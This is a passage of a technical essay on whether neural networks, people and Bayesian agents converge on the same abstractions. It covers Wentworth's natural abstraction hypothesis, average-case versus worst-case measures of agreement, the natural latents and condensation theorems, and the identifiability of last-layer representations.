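# Average-case and worst-case convergence of abstractions between learners

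## What it means for learners to share an abstraction, on average and in the worst case

Convergence of abstractions is the tendency of different learners to arrive at the same concepts. A learner is any system that builds a model of its environment from data, such as a neural network, a person, or an idealised Bayesian reasoner. Psychologists have long asked whether people from different cultures sort the world into the same categories. Neuroscientists compare activity across brains, and machine learning researchers compare networks that differ in design or only in the random numbers used to start training. The question also matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, because people express their wishes in human concepts, which a machine may not have.

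People share the concepts "cat" and "pain", two examples from *Convergence of abstractions*, yet they argue over whether a colour is blue or green and over how "freedom" applies to a given case. Whether this counts as convergence depends on which learners and which inputs the claim covers. "Learners share the concept of an apple" can mean that typical learners agree about typical apples, or that every capable learner agrees about every object anyone could present, including objects designed to make them disagree. Agreement about a hundred photographs from a supermarket would give some support to the first claim and almost none to the second.

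An abstraction is a summary that keeps the information about a thing that matters for prediction and drops the rest. For example, a complete description of a few litres of air would list the position and velocity of every molecule, which is well over 10^23 numbers. But to predict whether the container will burst, one needs only the temperature, the volume and the amount of gas.

A latent is a variable that a learner does not observe but uses to explain what it does observe. Temperature is an example. A person sees the mercury climb in a thermometer, feels warmth on the skin and hears a pot lid rattle, and explains all three by temperature, which nobody sees directly. A neural network that models a gas has to hold such a variable somewhere in its activations, the numbers that its units produce as it processes an input. The activations are the network's representation of the input. *Similarity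 of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde et al., 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, defines a representation as a table for a set of inputs, in which each row contains the activations at a given layer for one input.

Two networks can hold the same abstraction in different representations. One might store temperature in a single unit, while another spreads it over a thousand units or stores it with the sign flipped. Comparing abstractions therefore requires translating between representations, and the details of the translation matter.

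### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The best-known general claim that learners converge is the natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2021 project announcement, he splits it into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits into a summary with many fewer dimensions than the system. The second, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language. The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

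"Far away" can mean distant in space, in time or along a chain of causes. A gear consists of many moving atoms, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to its angle of rotation. Wentworth explains the gas example by chaos. Balls that bounce elastically in a box conserve their total energy, their number and the volume they occupy. Collisions amplify the slightest uncertainty about everything else until a learner outside the box can know nothing about it, which leaves little to learn except the conserved quantities.

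Wentworth regards abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims, which one could test by simulating a realistic system and checking what information reaches its distant parts. He regards convergence as a more mathematical question to be settled by theorems, though in 2021 he was not sure what those theorems should be.

Abstractability can also hold without convergence. A reader commenting on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* distinguished a "useful" abstraction hypothesis, that good compact summaries exist, from a stronger "unique" one, that each phenomenon has only one natural summary. Abstractability requires only that useful summaries exist. Two learners could each find a different good summary, so convergence requires something close to uniqueness. The reader doubted uniqueness because competing schools persist within the sciences.

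Wentworth cites the speed at which children learn words as evidence for convergence among people. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, he observes that a baby picks up "apple" from one or two examples. There are so many possible rules for sorting one-megabyte images into apples and non-apples that, by his rough count, finding the right one by brute force would take about 2 to the power of a million labelled examples. So the baby must start with a much shorter list of candidate concepts, and the adult who says the word must be working from nearly the same list. This is a good argument, but it covers only human babies learning about ordinary objects like apples.

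The hypothesis refers to "a wide variety of cognitive architectures", but how wide is unclear. When the podcast's host, Daniel Filan, asked how many agents Wentworth had in mind and of what class, Wentworth answered that his mathematics did not address this yet. The critique *Abstractions are not Natural* describes learners that would fail to converge. If one system has a colour camera and another has a black-and-white one, only the first will form the concept "blue". Another example is a game on a 6-by-6 grid in which the player scores for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. A program under pressure to be short will probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", while a program with plenty of memory can list the right move for each of the 36 pixels and needs neither concept. If the scoring depends on the rim and the middle square instead, a short program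 will form concepts for those. The critique concludes that the hypothesis holds only for learners with similar senses, environments, constraints and goals, which would not be a very wide variety.

In his reply, Wentworth accepts part of this list. He agrees that learners must share most of their environment. He thinks different senses only raise the level of ability at which learners converge. For example, people cannot see infrared or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. He also thinks different constraints and goals should not matter, provided that the learners' situation rewards fairly general abilities and the learners acquire them. Under those conditions, a failure to converge across different constraints and goals would count against the hypothesis. On this version, the claim covers every generally capable learner in roughly our environment, which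 is a broad class with no precise boundary.

The exchange is almost entirely about learners and leaves open which inputs they have to agree on. Other critics have raised questions about both. *An Ontology of Representations* objects that researchers have seen different architectures converge after training on similar data, mostly photographs of human-scale objects, and that extending this result to all sufficiently capable intelligences is an enormous step. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, predicts that nearly any learner will compress an apple's some 10^25 degrees of freedom into a single object with a position and a momentum. Image classifiers and people also largely agree about natural photographs of apples, but they quickly disagree once someone optimises an image to exploit the difference between them. The essay instead makes the weaker claim that learners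 converge when they face similar pressures in similar environments, and that this convergence can be real and useful but still break under a change of architecture or under strong optimisation.

### Translation error

To put such claims side by side, one needs a measure of how far apart two learners are on a single input. Call the learners f and g, and write f(x) and g(x) for the numbers in which each holds its abstraction of an input x. A translation T is a rule that turns f's numbers into g's. The translation error is then

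d(f, g; x) = ‖T(f(x)) − g(x)‖,

the distance between the translated abstraction and the one that g actually forms, capped and scaled so that 0 means perfect agreement and 1 the worst possible disagreement.

T has to be fixed before anyone sees x. Otherwise one could pick a different rule for each input to carry f(x) to g(x), and any two learners would agree perfectly. In practice, researchers fit T once, on a sample drawn from the data distribution, which is the probabilities with which inputs occur in training or measurement. For example, one measure that Klabunde and colleagues describe takes the rotation that best lines up two networks' representations over a whole set of inputs, then scores each input by the angle that remains between its two representations.

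Which maps to allow for T is a matter of judgement. T should at least be able to reorder a network's units, since their numbering is arbitrary, and many measures also allow rotations. Some allow any invertible linear map, which can be too permissive. When a layer has more units than the sample has inputs, such a map can match almost any representation to any other, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the two networks learned the same thing. The error can also depend on the direction of translation. One can compute a grey picture from a colour picture but not the reverse, so translation works well from the learner with the colour camera to its black-and-white counterpart and badly in the other direction. Sharing an abstraction should require translation to work in both directions, so we define d as the larger of the two errors.

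Most published comparisons do not report results for individual inputs. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) divides a typical study into five components that the researcher controls: the data, the systems, the measurements of those systems, the space into which the measurements are mapped, and a function that produces a single alignment score. The data and systems correspond to inputs and learners. They are chosen separately, but the final score does not show the effect of either choice. Klabunde and colleagues warn that high similarity on one set of inputs does not imply similarity in general, since those inputs may have been easy and unfamiliar ones tend to reveal differences.

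*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) compares two networks' representations separately on inputs where their predictions agree and inputs where they disagree. The researchers suspected that the representations would differ most where the predictions did. However, three measures of overall similarity were higher on the inputs where the networks disagreed, and only a measure based on nearest neighbours was moderately lower.

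That result is also a reason to be careful about what d compares. f(x) and g(x) can stand for inner representations or for final answers, and learners can be similar in one without being similar in the other. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) shows this in both directions for simple linear networks, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) reports image classifiers that perform about equally well with highly dissimilar representations. For final answers, the translation is trivial because "apple" is the same label in both networks, so d is 0 when the labels match and 1 when they do not.

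A large error on an input unlike anything in the sample can mean either that the learners have different abstractions or only that T does not extrapolate. The error does the same harm in both cases to anyone who relies on the translation.

### Four readings of "learners converge"

Each translation error is specific to one pair of learners and one input. A general claim combines many such errors, either by averaging them or by requiring every one to be small, and this choice can be made separately for learners and for inputs. Let P be the probability distribution over learners that training produces, so that rerunning a training program with new random seeds gives draws from P. Let D be the data distribution, F a stated set of learners, X a stated set of inputs and ε a small tolerance.

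| Reading | Condition | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Average over learners and inputs | The mean of d(f, g; x), over f and g from P and x from D, is at most ε | Odd learners and odd inputs, if both are rare |
| Every learner, average input | For all f and g in F, the mean of d(f, g; x) over x from D is at most ε | Rare inputs on which a pair disagrees completely |
| Typical learners, every input | The mean, over f and g from P, of the largest d(f, g; x) in X is at most ε | Rare learners that match no other |
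| Every learner, every input | For all f and g in F and all x in X, d(f, g; x) is at most ε | Nothing within F and X |

Average-case convergence means that the error is small on average over a stated distribution, and worst-case convergence means that it is small for every member of a stated set. Either term can apply to inputs or to learners, and a result can be average-case over one and worst-case over the other, so the label should specify which is meant. The measurements behind the Platonic representation hypothesis, the conjecture that large networks are approaching one shared model of reality, are averages over inputs. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives a guarantee that holds for every learner, on average over inputs. It covers latents that make parts of the world independent of each other and that a learner can infer from each part alone.

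Since a mean never exceeds a maximum, some readings imply others. Provided that P produces only learners in F and D only inputs in X, "every learner, every input" implies the other three, and each mixed reading implies the average over both. No other implication holds in general. If half of all training runs answer one way on a rare class of inputs and half the other way, every pair of learners agrees on average over inputs, but a random pair has an even chance of disagreeing on the rare ones. Agreement between typical learners on every input also doesn't imply agreement between all learners. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth describes a learner that encrypts its input and decrypts its output, so its behaviour can be optimal while its inner workings look like noise. If training almost never produces such a learner, typical learners may still agree on every input, but a claim about the representations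 of every learner is false. Wentworth concludes that optimal behaviour alone does not guarantee shared inner structure, which must come from further pressures, such as a need for strategies that survive small changes in the data.

The order in which the learners and the input are chosen also matters. Suppose there are a million possible inputs and a great many networks, each wrong on exactly one input, chosen independently at random. Two randomly drawn networks have about a two-in-a-million chance of disagreeing on an input fixed in advance, but once the networks are drawn, there are almost always two inputs on which they disagree. "Typical learners, every input" in the table is the demanding version, in which the input may depend on the learners. It is the version to use when an adversary can study the systems before choosing what to show them.

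The mean error gives limited information about the error on individual inputs. If the mean error is ε, then the share of typical data with an error above some level t is at most ε/t, so a mean of 0.01 leaves at most 10% of inputs with an error above 0.1. For a single input that occurs with probability p, the error is at most ε/p. This bound is informative only when p is larger than ε, because the error can never exceed 1.

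### Readings in between

Hardly anyone needs every possible learner to agree on every input, but agreement on average is often too weak to rely on. Several conditions fall between these two requirements.

For learners, one can ask for a guarantee that holds with high probability over training runs, meaning that if someone trains two networks afresh, the chance that their error exceeds ε is at most some small δ. This is more useful than a mean over runs to a developer who will deploy the product of a single run, because the mean error can be low even when a few runs have very large errors. If 300 independent pairs all pass, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 pair in 100 would fail, but this test requires training 600 networks, which nobody is likely to do with a very large model.

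For inputs, one can require a small average error under every distribution in a family, such as distributions of photographs from other cameras, countries or seasons. A mathematically convenient family contains every distribution that makes no input more than K times as probable as D does. If the average error under D is ε, the average error under any of these distributions is at most Kε, so a small average error under D already covers mild shifts in the data. Setting K to 1 gives the ordinary average. At the other extreme, the family of all distributions over X includes those that put all their weight on one input, so the condition becomes a worst case.

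A third option restricts the search instead of the inputs. It requires that no search procedure within a given compute budget can find an input with a large error, though such inputs may exist. Cryptography relies on the same kind of guarantee, since a key that decrypts the message always exists but finding it takes too much computation. Drawing an input at random from D is itself a search that takes very little compute, so the guarantee also makes large errors unlikely on random inputs from D. The guarantee can lapse without any change in the learners, because compute budgets grow and search methods improve. It also depends on access, since someone who has a network's weights can search in ways that someone who can only query it cannot.

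### A region of one in a million

If two classifiers sort photographs into apples and everything else, and each is wrong on 1% of typical data, they disagree on at most 2% of that data, because one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree. This bound depends only on their accuracy, not on how they work internally.

Real networks tend to stay below that ceiling. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) reports that two training runs of one architecture disagree about as often as either of them errs. It includes a proof that the two rates are equal, on average over runs, when the runs taken together are neither overconfident nor underconfident. For the apple classifiers, that would mean disagreement on 1% of the data. With only two classes, both would then be wrong together on 0.5% of the data, fifty times as often as if their errors were independent.

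Both error rates depend only on pictures that the data distribution produces. The classifiers could therefore disagree about every other picture, including patterns that someone computed pixel by pixel, and the 2% bound would still hold.

The same thing can happen in a small enough region inside the distribution. Suppose the two classifiers always disagree on a region of inputs that has a probability of one in a million. If they disagreed on 1% of the data before, they now disagree on at most 1.0001%. A test set of 10,000 photographs has about a 1% chance of containing even one from the region. Ten million random photographs would contain about ten, but they would also produce around 100,000 ordinary disagreements. That count varies by about 300 in either direction from one test to the next by chance alone, so ten more would not be noticeable.

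The classifiers disagree on every photograph in the region, so anyone who knows where it is can produce a disagreement at will with a single photograph. Without any clue to its location, a searcher does no better than the tester and should expect about a million tries per hit. A hint that the region lies within some thousandth of the data reduces this to about a thousand. A searcher could find an ordinary disagreement by trying only a hundred or so random pictures, but ordinary disagreements are scattered and hard to predict. The readings between the average and worst case also differ here. A shift in the data that makes inputs up to ten times as common raises the region's share to at most one in 100,000, which is still negligible, whereas a shift by a factor of a million could make the region fill the whole distribution.

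Wentworth makes a claim that would rule out such regions if it held for trained learners. In the comments under *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he argues that natural abstractions form an approximately discrete set, with none arbitrarily close to another. A tribe on an equatorial island may have no concept of snow, but two people who do have one will not have slightly different intuitive notions of it. If "close" means close on average over typical data, then a small enough average error leaves room for only one abstraction, and learners that agree on typical data agree everywhere. Discreteness would rule out the two apple classifiers, which are almost identical on average but opposed on one region. One can test the claim by looking for trained learners that agree on typical data but disagree on inputs found by deliberate search. According to *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*,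 image classifiers and people are already such a pair. Wentworth could answer that an image classifier is too narrow a learner to have found the natural abstraction, since his version of the hypothesis covers only learners with general abilities. That would save the hypothesis, but anyone relying on it for a particular system would first have to show that the system is capable enough.

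## Natural latents: a guarantee over every learner that is still an average over inputs

In 2021, Wentworth expected theorems to settle whether learners converge, but he did not yet know which theorems. In September 2025, he and David Lorell proved two in *Natural Latents*. Wentworth and Lorell ask when one learner can be certain that another learner's concepts determine its own, whatever those other concepts are. This is a worst-case question about learners, which fits the research programme's target, given as "Worst Case" in the *Natural abstractions* entry of Shallow Review, a survey of alignment research. The theorems cover every learner in a broad class, but once they allow for any error, they bound only its average over inputs.

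### Alice, Bob and what they observe

The learners are two idealised Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who each model the same environment. Each model assigns probabilities to two observables, X₁ and X₂, and to a latent that explains them. The observables are usually parts of the world separated in space or time, such as two small patches of a photograph of a bicycle.

Alice and Bob make the same predictions, meaning that both models give every combination of X₁ and X₂ the same probability. Their latents could still differ, because two theories can agree on everything observable and have completely different internal structures, a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised. So Wentworth and Lorell require both latents to satisfy a further condition, mediation, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent. Suppose someone rolls a die of unknown bias a thousand times.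 The first 500 rolls help to predict the rest, but only because they give information about the bias. They don't help someone who already knows the bias, so the bias mediates between the two halves.

Alice's latent is a natural latent if it also satisfies redundancy, which means that X₁ and X₂ each determine its value on their own. The bicycle's colour is redundant if either patch alone is enough to identify it.

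### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

The central result is that any latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂ determines any latent that is redundant between them. Suppose Bob's latent mediates, but for some value of it the bicycle could still be red or blue. Given that value, each patch could be either colour and the patches are independent, so the first would sometimes be red while the second was blue. But this never happens, because both patches show the same bicycle. Each value of Bob's latent must therefore leave only one colour possible.

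So if Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent determines it. The argument assumes only the conditions on Bob's predictions and mediation, so it holds for any Bob who satisfies them. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that no other kind of latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent. This satisfies mediation, because someone who already knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. If every latent open to Bob determines Alice's latent, then X₁ must determine it. Bob could also choose X₂, so X₂ must determine it too. These two requirements together make up the redundancy condition.

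The guarantee is useful only where a natural latent exists, and often none does. An exact one requires some feature of X₁ that always equals some feature of X₂, with no other connection between X₁ and X₂. For example, if two strings of bits always have the same first half and their second halves are separate coin flips, the shared half is a natural latent. Interesting real cases are usually approximate, as when a small pocket of gas gives a very precise but not perfect estimate of the temperature in the whole container.

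### Which learners the theorems cover

"Every learner" here means every agent that gives X₁ and X₂ the same probabilities as Alice and whose latent fully explains the connection between them. Bob's latent could combine the colour of the bicycle with the name of the photographer, or record every pixel of the first patch, and it would still determine the colour. He can also disagree with Alice about everything except X₁ and X₂.

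These conditions still exclude many real learners. The theorems require exact agreement in predictions, but trained networks agree only approximately. The activations in one layer of a network satisfy mediation, and so can qualify as Bob's latent, only if they account for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, and someone would have to check this for each network. Alice and Bob must also divide their observations into the same two parts.

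### The error bound

For the approximate version, Wentworth and Lorell measure error by conditional entropy. H(A | B) is the uncertainty about A, in bits, that remains on average after one learns B. It is zero if B determines A, and one bit if A is still a fair coin toss. Let Λ be the mediator and Λ′ the redundant latent. The redundancy error ε_red is the larger of H(Λ′ | X₁) and H(Λ′ | X₂). The mediation error ε_med is the KL divergence (the average log-ratio) between the actual distribution and one in which X₁ and X₂ are exactly independent given Λ. The theorem then becomes

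H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Their proof manipulates diagrams of the dependencies between variables, but the bound also follows from adding up uncertainties. Someone who knows both Λ and X₁ has at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Λ′. Someone who knows only Λ also lacks whatever X₁ would add about Λ′. That extra information is at most ε_med bits from the dependence between X₁ and X₂ that Λ doesn't explain, plus at most ε_red bits about the part of Λ′ that X₂ doesn't determine. Adding the three amounts gives the bound.

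Every term in the guarantee is an average over the distribution that Alice and Bob share. The guarantee holds for each Bob separately, but it limits the error on any particular input only through that input's share of the average.

An earlier post on the same mathematics, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, leaves open whether low conditional entropy implies that some fixed rule gives the right value with high probability. It does, because one can always guess the most probable value given the input. If that value has probability m, the entropy for that input is at least −log₂ m, which is at least 1.44 × (1 − m). Averaged over inputs, the error rate is therefore at most 0.69 times the conditional entropy in bits. For example, a conditional entropy of 0.01 bits means that at most 0.7% of guesses are wrong on average.

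### A coin with a bias near one half

*Natural Latents* contains a worked example of the bound. Carol has a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which amounts to whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she flips it another 1,000 times and does the same. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant: the first batch determines it exactly, and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it on average. (It is not a natural latent, because the two batches remain correlated for someone who knows only the median.)

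By the theorem, the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Only one batch contributes redundancy error, so a more careful calculation halves the bound to 0.058 bits. A normal approximation to the coin flips gives an actual uncertainty of about 0.041 bits, so the bound is reasonably tight.

That uncertainty is very unevenly distributed. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, heads will almost certainly win a batch of 1,000. If the coin is fair, knowing its bias doesn't help predict which side will win. Wentworth and Lorell check their result by noting that the uncertainty is concentrated at biases within about 0.03 of one half, which make up 6% of all coins. If each of those coins left one full bit of uncertainty, the average over all coins would be 0.06 bits, close to what they computed. By the normal approximation, this 6% of coins accounts for about 93% of the uncertainty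 about the median. These coins leave 0.64 bits on average, rising to one bit for a fair coin. The other 94% leave an average of about 0.003 bits.

So translation from bias to median is nearly perfect for most coins but close to useless for a few, and anyone who can choose the coin can make the translation fail by picking a fair coin.

Rarer failures affect the bound even less. Suppose Alice's latent has 2²⁰ possible values, about a million, and Bob's latent determines it perfectly except with a probability of one in a million. In those exceptional cases, Bob's latent reveals the failure but leaves all 2²⁰ values equally likely. The uncertainty is then 20 bits, the maximum possible, but it adds only 20 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.00002 bits to the average. If Bob's latent does not reveal when the translation fails, the uncertainty about whether it has failed adds roughly another 0.00002 bits. Each figure is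 less than a thousandth of the redundancy error in the coin example. A bound of 0.01 bits on this latent would allow complete but detectable failure on one input in 2,000.

### What a guarantee for each input would need

Requiring that each observable, whatever its value, predicts Alice's latent with high probability is not enough, as a small example shows. Suppose a garden has two sensors that each report either "hot" or "cold", with equal frequency, and the two disagree once in two million readings. Alice's latent is the first sensor's report. It satisfies mediation exactly and is very nearly redundant, because the second sensor leaves only about 0.00001 bits of uncertainty about it.

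Bob's latent can be "hot", "cold" or "faulty". When it is "hot" or "cold", both sensors report that value. It is "faulty" with a probability of one in a million, and then each sensor independently reports "hot" or "cold" at random. Half of these random pairs disagree, so Bob expects one disagreement in two million, as Alice does. Bob therefore makes exactly the same predictions as Alice, and his latent mediates exactly, so the theorem covers him. But when his latent is "faulty", it contains no information about Alice's.

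The theorem still holds, because one bit of uncertainty in one case per million averages to 0.000001 bits. More reliable sensors would make the faulty state rarer, but translation in that state would be just as bad. Only sensors that never disagree would rule out such a Bob.

A guarantee for every learner of this kind and every input would therefore need exact redundancy, meaning that the two observables give the same value for Alice's latent on every input in the stated set. Mediation could stay approximate if its error is limited for each combination of X₁ and X₂ instead of on average. For example, each combination might have to be between half and twice as probable as it would be under independence. The argument about red and blue patches then works separately for each value of Bob's latent, because a red patch and a blue patch would still have to co-occur with positive probability.

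A commenter in a discussion of *Natural Latents* calls probabilities of zero "extremely load-bearing" in the exact case. Data from real sensors and texts rarely have them. Even exact redundancy guarantees nothing about inputs outside the distribution that Alice and Bob share. Those inputs may include adversarial ones, which someone finds by searching for a failure.

### Rare events and the resampling theorem

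Rare events have also caused problems in the mathematics. Under the deterministic definition of redundancy above, each observable fixes the value of the latent. Wentworth and Lorell also use a weaker, stochastic definition, under which someone who knows either observable learns nothing more about the latent from the other. Each observable may leave the latent uncertain, as long as both give the same probability distribution over its values. They conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with a comparable error, which would make the weaker and more common kind nearly as useful.

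A step towards a proof appeared in August 2025 in Wentworth and Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. If X₁ and X₂ contain nearly the same information about a latent, replacing the latent's value with a new one drawn from its distribution given X₂ alone should do little harm. Wentworth and Lorell believed they had proved that the new latent's redundancy error, measured by KL divergence, was at most nine times the sum of the original latent's errors.

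Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that the proof was wrong and the theorem was false. Their first counterexample had a ratio above 10, and stronger ones showed that no fixed factor would work. In one of these, a few outcomes have nearly all the probability, while others have probabilities around 10⁻⁹⁰. Wentworth and Lorell had found similar cases in their own numerical searches, with almost all the probability on one outcome, and had taken them for rounding errors.

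Rare outcomes did break the proof. The proof replaced the KL divergence with a simpler formula, twice the squared distance between the square roots of the probabilities. The two are nearly equal when both distributions give each outcome nearly the same probability. Shrinking all the errors towards zero was supposed to ensure this, but it shrinks both probabilities of a rare outcome together without changing their ratio. If one distribution gives an outcome a probability of one in a million and the other one in a billion, the true divergence is about three times what the formula gives, and this remains so if both probabilities are a thousand times smaller. The mismatch grows without limit as the ratio becomes more extreme.

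In October 2025, Lorell proved a version of the theorem that instead uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. No outcome can be more than twice as probable under either distribution as under the average, so each outcome adds at most its average probability, in bits, to the total. With errors measured this way, resampling produces a latent whose mediation and redundancy errors are each at most five times the sum of the original errors. This repairs the theorem but makes the error measure even less sensitive to rare inputs. A complete failure with a probability of one in a million now adds at most 0.000001 bits, however many values the latent has.

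The flaw also invalidated the August 2025 proof of the full conjecture, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen then tried to prove the conjecture. In *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, Harwood pointed out that two simple deterministic latents are always available: a constant, which works well when X₁ and X₂ are nearly independent, and a copy of one observable, which works well when they are nearly identical. In numerical searches over small cases, Harwood and Gillen found that the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one, but they could not prove a general limit.

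A year after the failed proof, Lorell obtained a new one with the help of language models and checked it in the proof language Lean. It establishes the conjecture with a factor of 1,771, which other contributors have since reduced to 96. That factor is still too large for most purposes. A stochastic latent with a total error of 0.01 bits guarantees only a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 0.96 bits, which is almost no guarantee for a yes-or-no concept. The true factor may be close to 2, but the errors would still be averages over inputs.

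The two translation theorems in *Natural Latents* do not rely on resampling, so none of this affects them.

### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, whereas people and networks have many concepts that build on one another. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) deals with whole systems of latents. Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory with an information desk where clerks answer visitors' questions from a set of notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor has several questions, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag, and the aim is to fetch as little text as possible. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so putting that material in a separate notebook with both tags saves text whenever a visitor asks about both subjects.

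In the formal theory, the answers are random variables, the notebooks are latents, and conditional entropy replaces the amount of text. For any set of questions, the latents that a clerk fetches must contain at least as much information as the answers. A condensation is perfect if the latents contain exactly that much for every set of questions.

Eisenstat proves that two perfect condensations of the same variables correspond. Each latent, grouped with all the more general latents above it (those whose tags include all of its own), determines the matching group in the other condensation, and vice versa. For imperfect condensations, another theorem bounds the conditional entropy of one condensation's latents given a somewhat larger group of the other's, to allow for information that has leaked into neighbouring concepts.

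Condensation covers a narrower class of learners than natural latents do. With natural latents, only Alice's latent has to be natural, and Bob can use any mediator. In condensation, both learners must organise their information well, for small sets of questions as well as for everything at once. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) illustrates this with 36 points in four clusters, arranged in two groups. A model that predicts each point from all the points before it can be perfectly accurate, but it organises the information badly for most subsets of points. So does a model that generates all 36 points from one block of random numbers. A model with separate latents for the centre of each cluster and each group does much better, because a few points are enough to estimate a centre fairly precisely. The theorem therefore applies to a network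 trained to predict the next item in a sequence only if the network has also organised its internal variables well, however accurate its predictions are.

In return, condensation gives more information about the learners that do qualify, because it matches a hierarchy of concepts instead of a single one. Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of condensation.

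It is unclear how far the theorem extends to real data. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat describes conditions under which two systems of latents match nearly one to one. These conditions require the latents to differ clearly in scale. In a picture of a tree, for example, one latent might describe the position of the whole tree and another the shape of a branch. The two latents stay separate if the tree is much larger than the branch, because an observer can then infer the tree's position without looking at the branch, but information about the two mixes if their sizes are similar. Eisenstat gives reasons to think that many natural distributions, including the colours at different points of a visual scene, will not meet his conditions. He expects that weaker versions may still apply, where each latent of one learner is determined by a small group of the other's latents.

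As before, the guarantee over inputs is only an average, because the scores and bounds are entropies. Demski also describes an algorithmic version of the theory, which replaces entropy with the length of the shortest description and so applies to a particular body of data instead of a probability distribution. This does not give a worst-case guarantee either. Suppose two learners' descriptions of a million items match except for one item, on which they have nothing in common. Correcting the mismatch takes about 20 bits to identify the item and, if the concept has 2²⁰ values, another 20 to give the right one. Over a million items, that averages 0.00004 bits per item, the same as for the hidden failure above.

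### Do real learners meet the conditions?

None of these theorems shows that a trained network, or a person, has natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect them. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂, so a system that predicts one from the other through a narrow channel should tend to represent it. It is also the largest variable that is redundant between them, so a system that must work even when it loses individual inputs should tend to represent it too. Both arguments are plausible, but they describe tendencies, and neither bounds how far a given network might be from having a natural latent.

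Critics made this complaint about Wentworth's earlier mathematics in 2023, arguing that its theorems did not support the research programme's main claims, such as that useful summaries are small or that most learners use the same ones. Wentworth largely agreed and conceded that he had overstated one of his results. The critics also objected that his theorems applied at infinite distance, whereas useful abstractions work at finite distances. For example, a gear's speed matters to someone nearby but not to anyone in another galaxy. He accepted this too, and the 2025 theorems answer the objection because they apply to any two observables and have explicit error bounds.

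Wentworth and the critics disagreed about the choice of variables. Suppose two particles are always both on the left of a room or both on the right. If the observables are the two positions, each one reveals the side, so the side is redundant. If the observables are instead the particles' centre of mass and the distance between them, only the centre of mass reveals the side, so the side is no longer redundant. Wentworth replied that physics is local, which gives learners a strongly preferred way of dividing up the world, and that no sensible learner would mix variables from distant places. The critics answered that physicists routinely use the centre of mass. *Natural Latents* does not settle the disagreement, because it assumes that Alice and Bob have already agreed on X₁ and X₂. This assumption seems mild for two people looking at a bicycle, but it is stronger for a person and a language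 model, because their observations come in very different forms.

The critics also worried that no major experiment had tested the hypothesis, almost two years after Wentworth announced the project and more than three after he began working on natural abstractions. Wentworth said he had run some simple checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits, but was still working out the details of the theory and did not want to measure the wrong thing. Another commenter said the programme needed to engage with learning theory. If all minds are supposed to learn the same abstractions, the commenter argued, researchers should ask which abstractions minds can learn from a realistic amount of data and computation.

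The most important objection for anyone who wants to read concepts out of a network is also about computation. Entropy measures whether one variable determines another, not how hard it is to compute one from the other. A one-way function scrambles its input so that the result still determines the original, but recovering the original would take far too much computation. If Bob stores the colour of the bicycle in scrambled form, his latent determines Alice's exactly and the theorem holds with zero error, but in practice Alice cannot recover the colour from it. Wentworth agreed in 2023 that his results left out how learners encode their abstractions, and said this had become his main line of work. The 2025 theorems are still about entropy alone, so even a network that met all their conditions could hold the concept in a form that no probe (a small classifier that reads concepts from activations)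 would detect.

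## Whether learners that predict alike must represent alike

The theorems on natural latents apply to Bayesian agents that make the same predictions, and they allow one agent to hold a concept in a scrambled form that the other cannot read. Another theorem rules this out for the last layer of a large family of neural networks. If two of these networks make exactly the same predictions, a linear map turns the last-layer representation of one into that of the other. But two networks that make nearly the same predictions can still have completely different representations.

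### Equal predictions

The family consists of networks that score outputs by an inner product. Such a network turns an input x into a list of M numbers, its embedding e(x), and keeps another list of M numbers, the unembedding u(y), for each possible output y. The score of y is the inner product e(x)·u(y), which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Researchers call these scores logits. The network turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

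p(y | x) = exp(e(x)·u(y)) / (the sum of these exponentials over all outputs).

In a language model, x is the text so far and y is the next token, which is a word or part of one. In an image classifier, x is a picture and y is a label.

Identifiability is the extent to which a model's predictions determine its inner structure. According to *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020), the predictions of these networks determine the embedding up to an invertible linear map. The proof is short. Pick a reference output y₀ and compare another output's log-probability with it. Both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels:

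log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = e(x)·(u(y) − u(y₀)).

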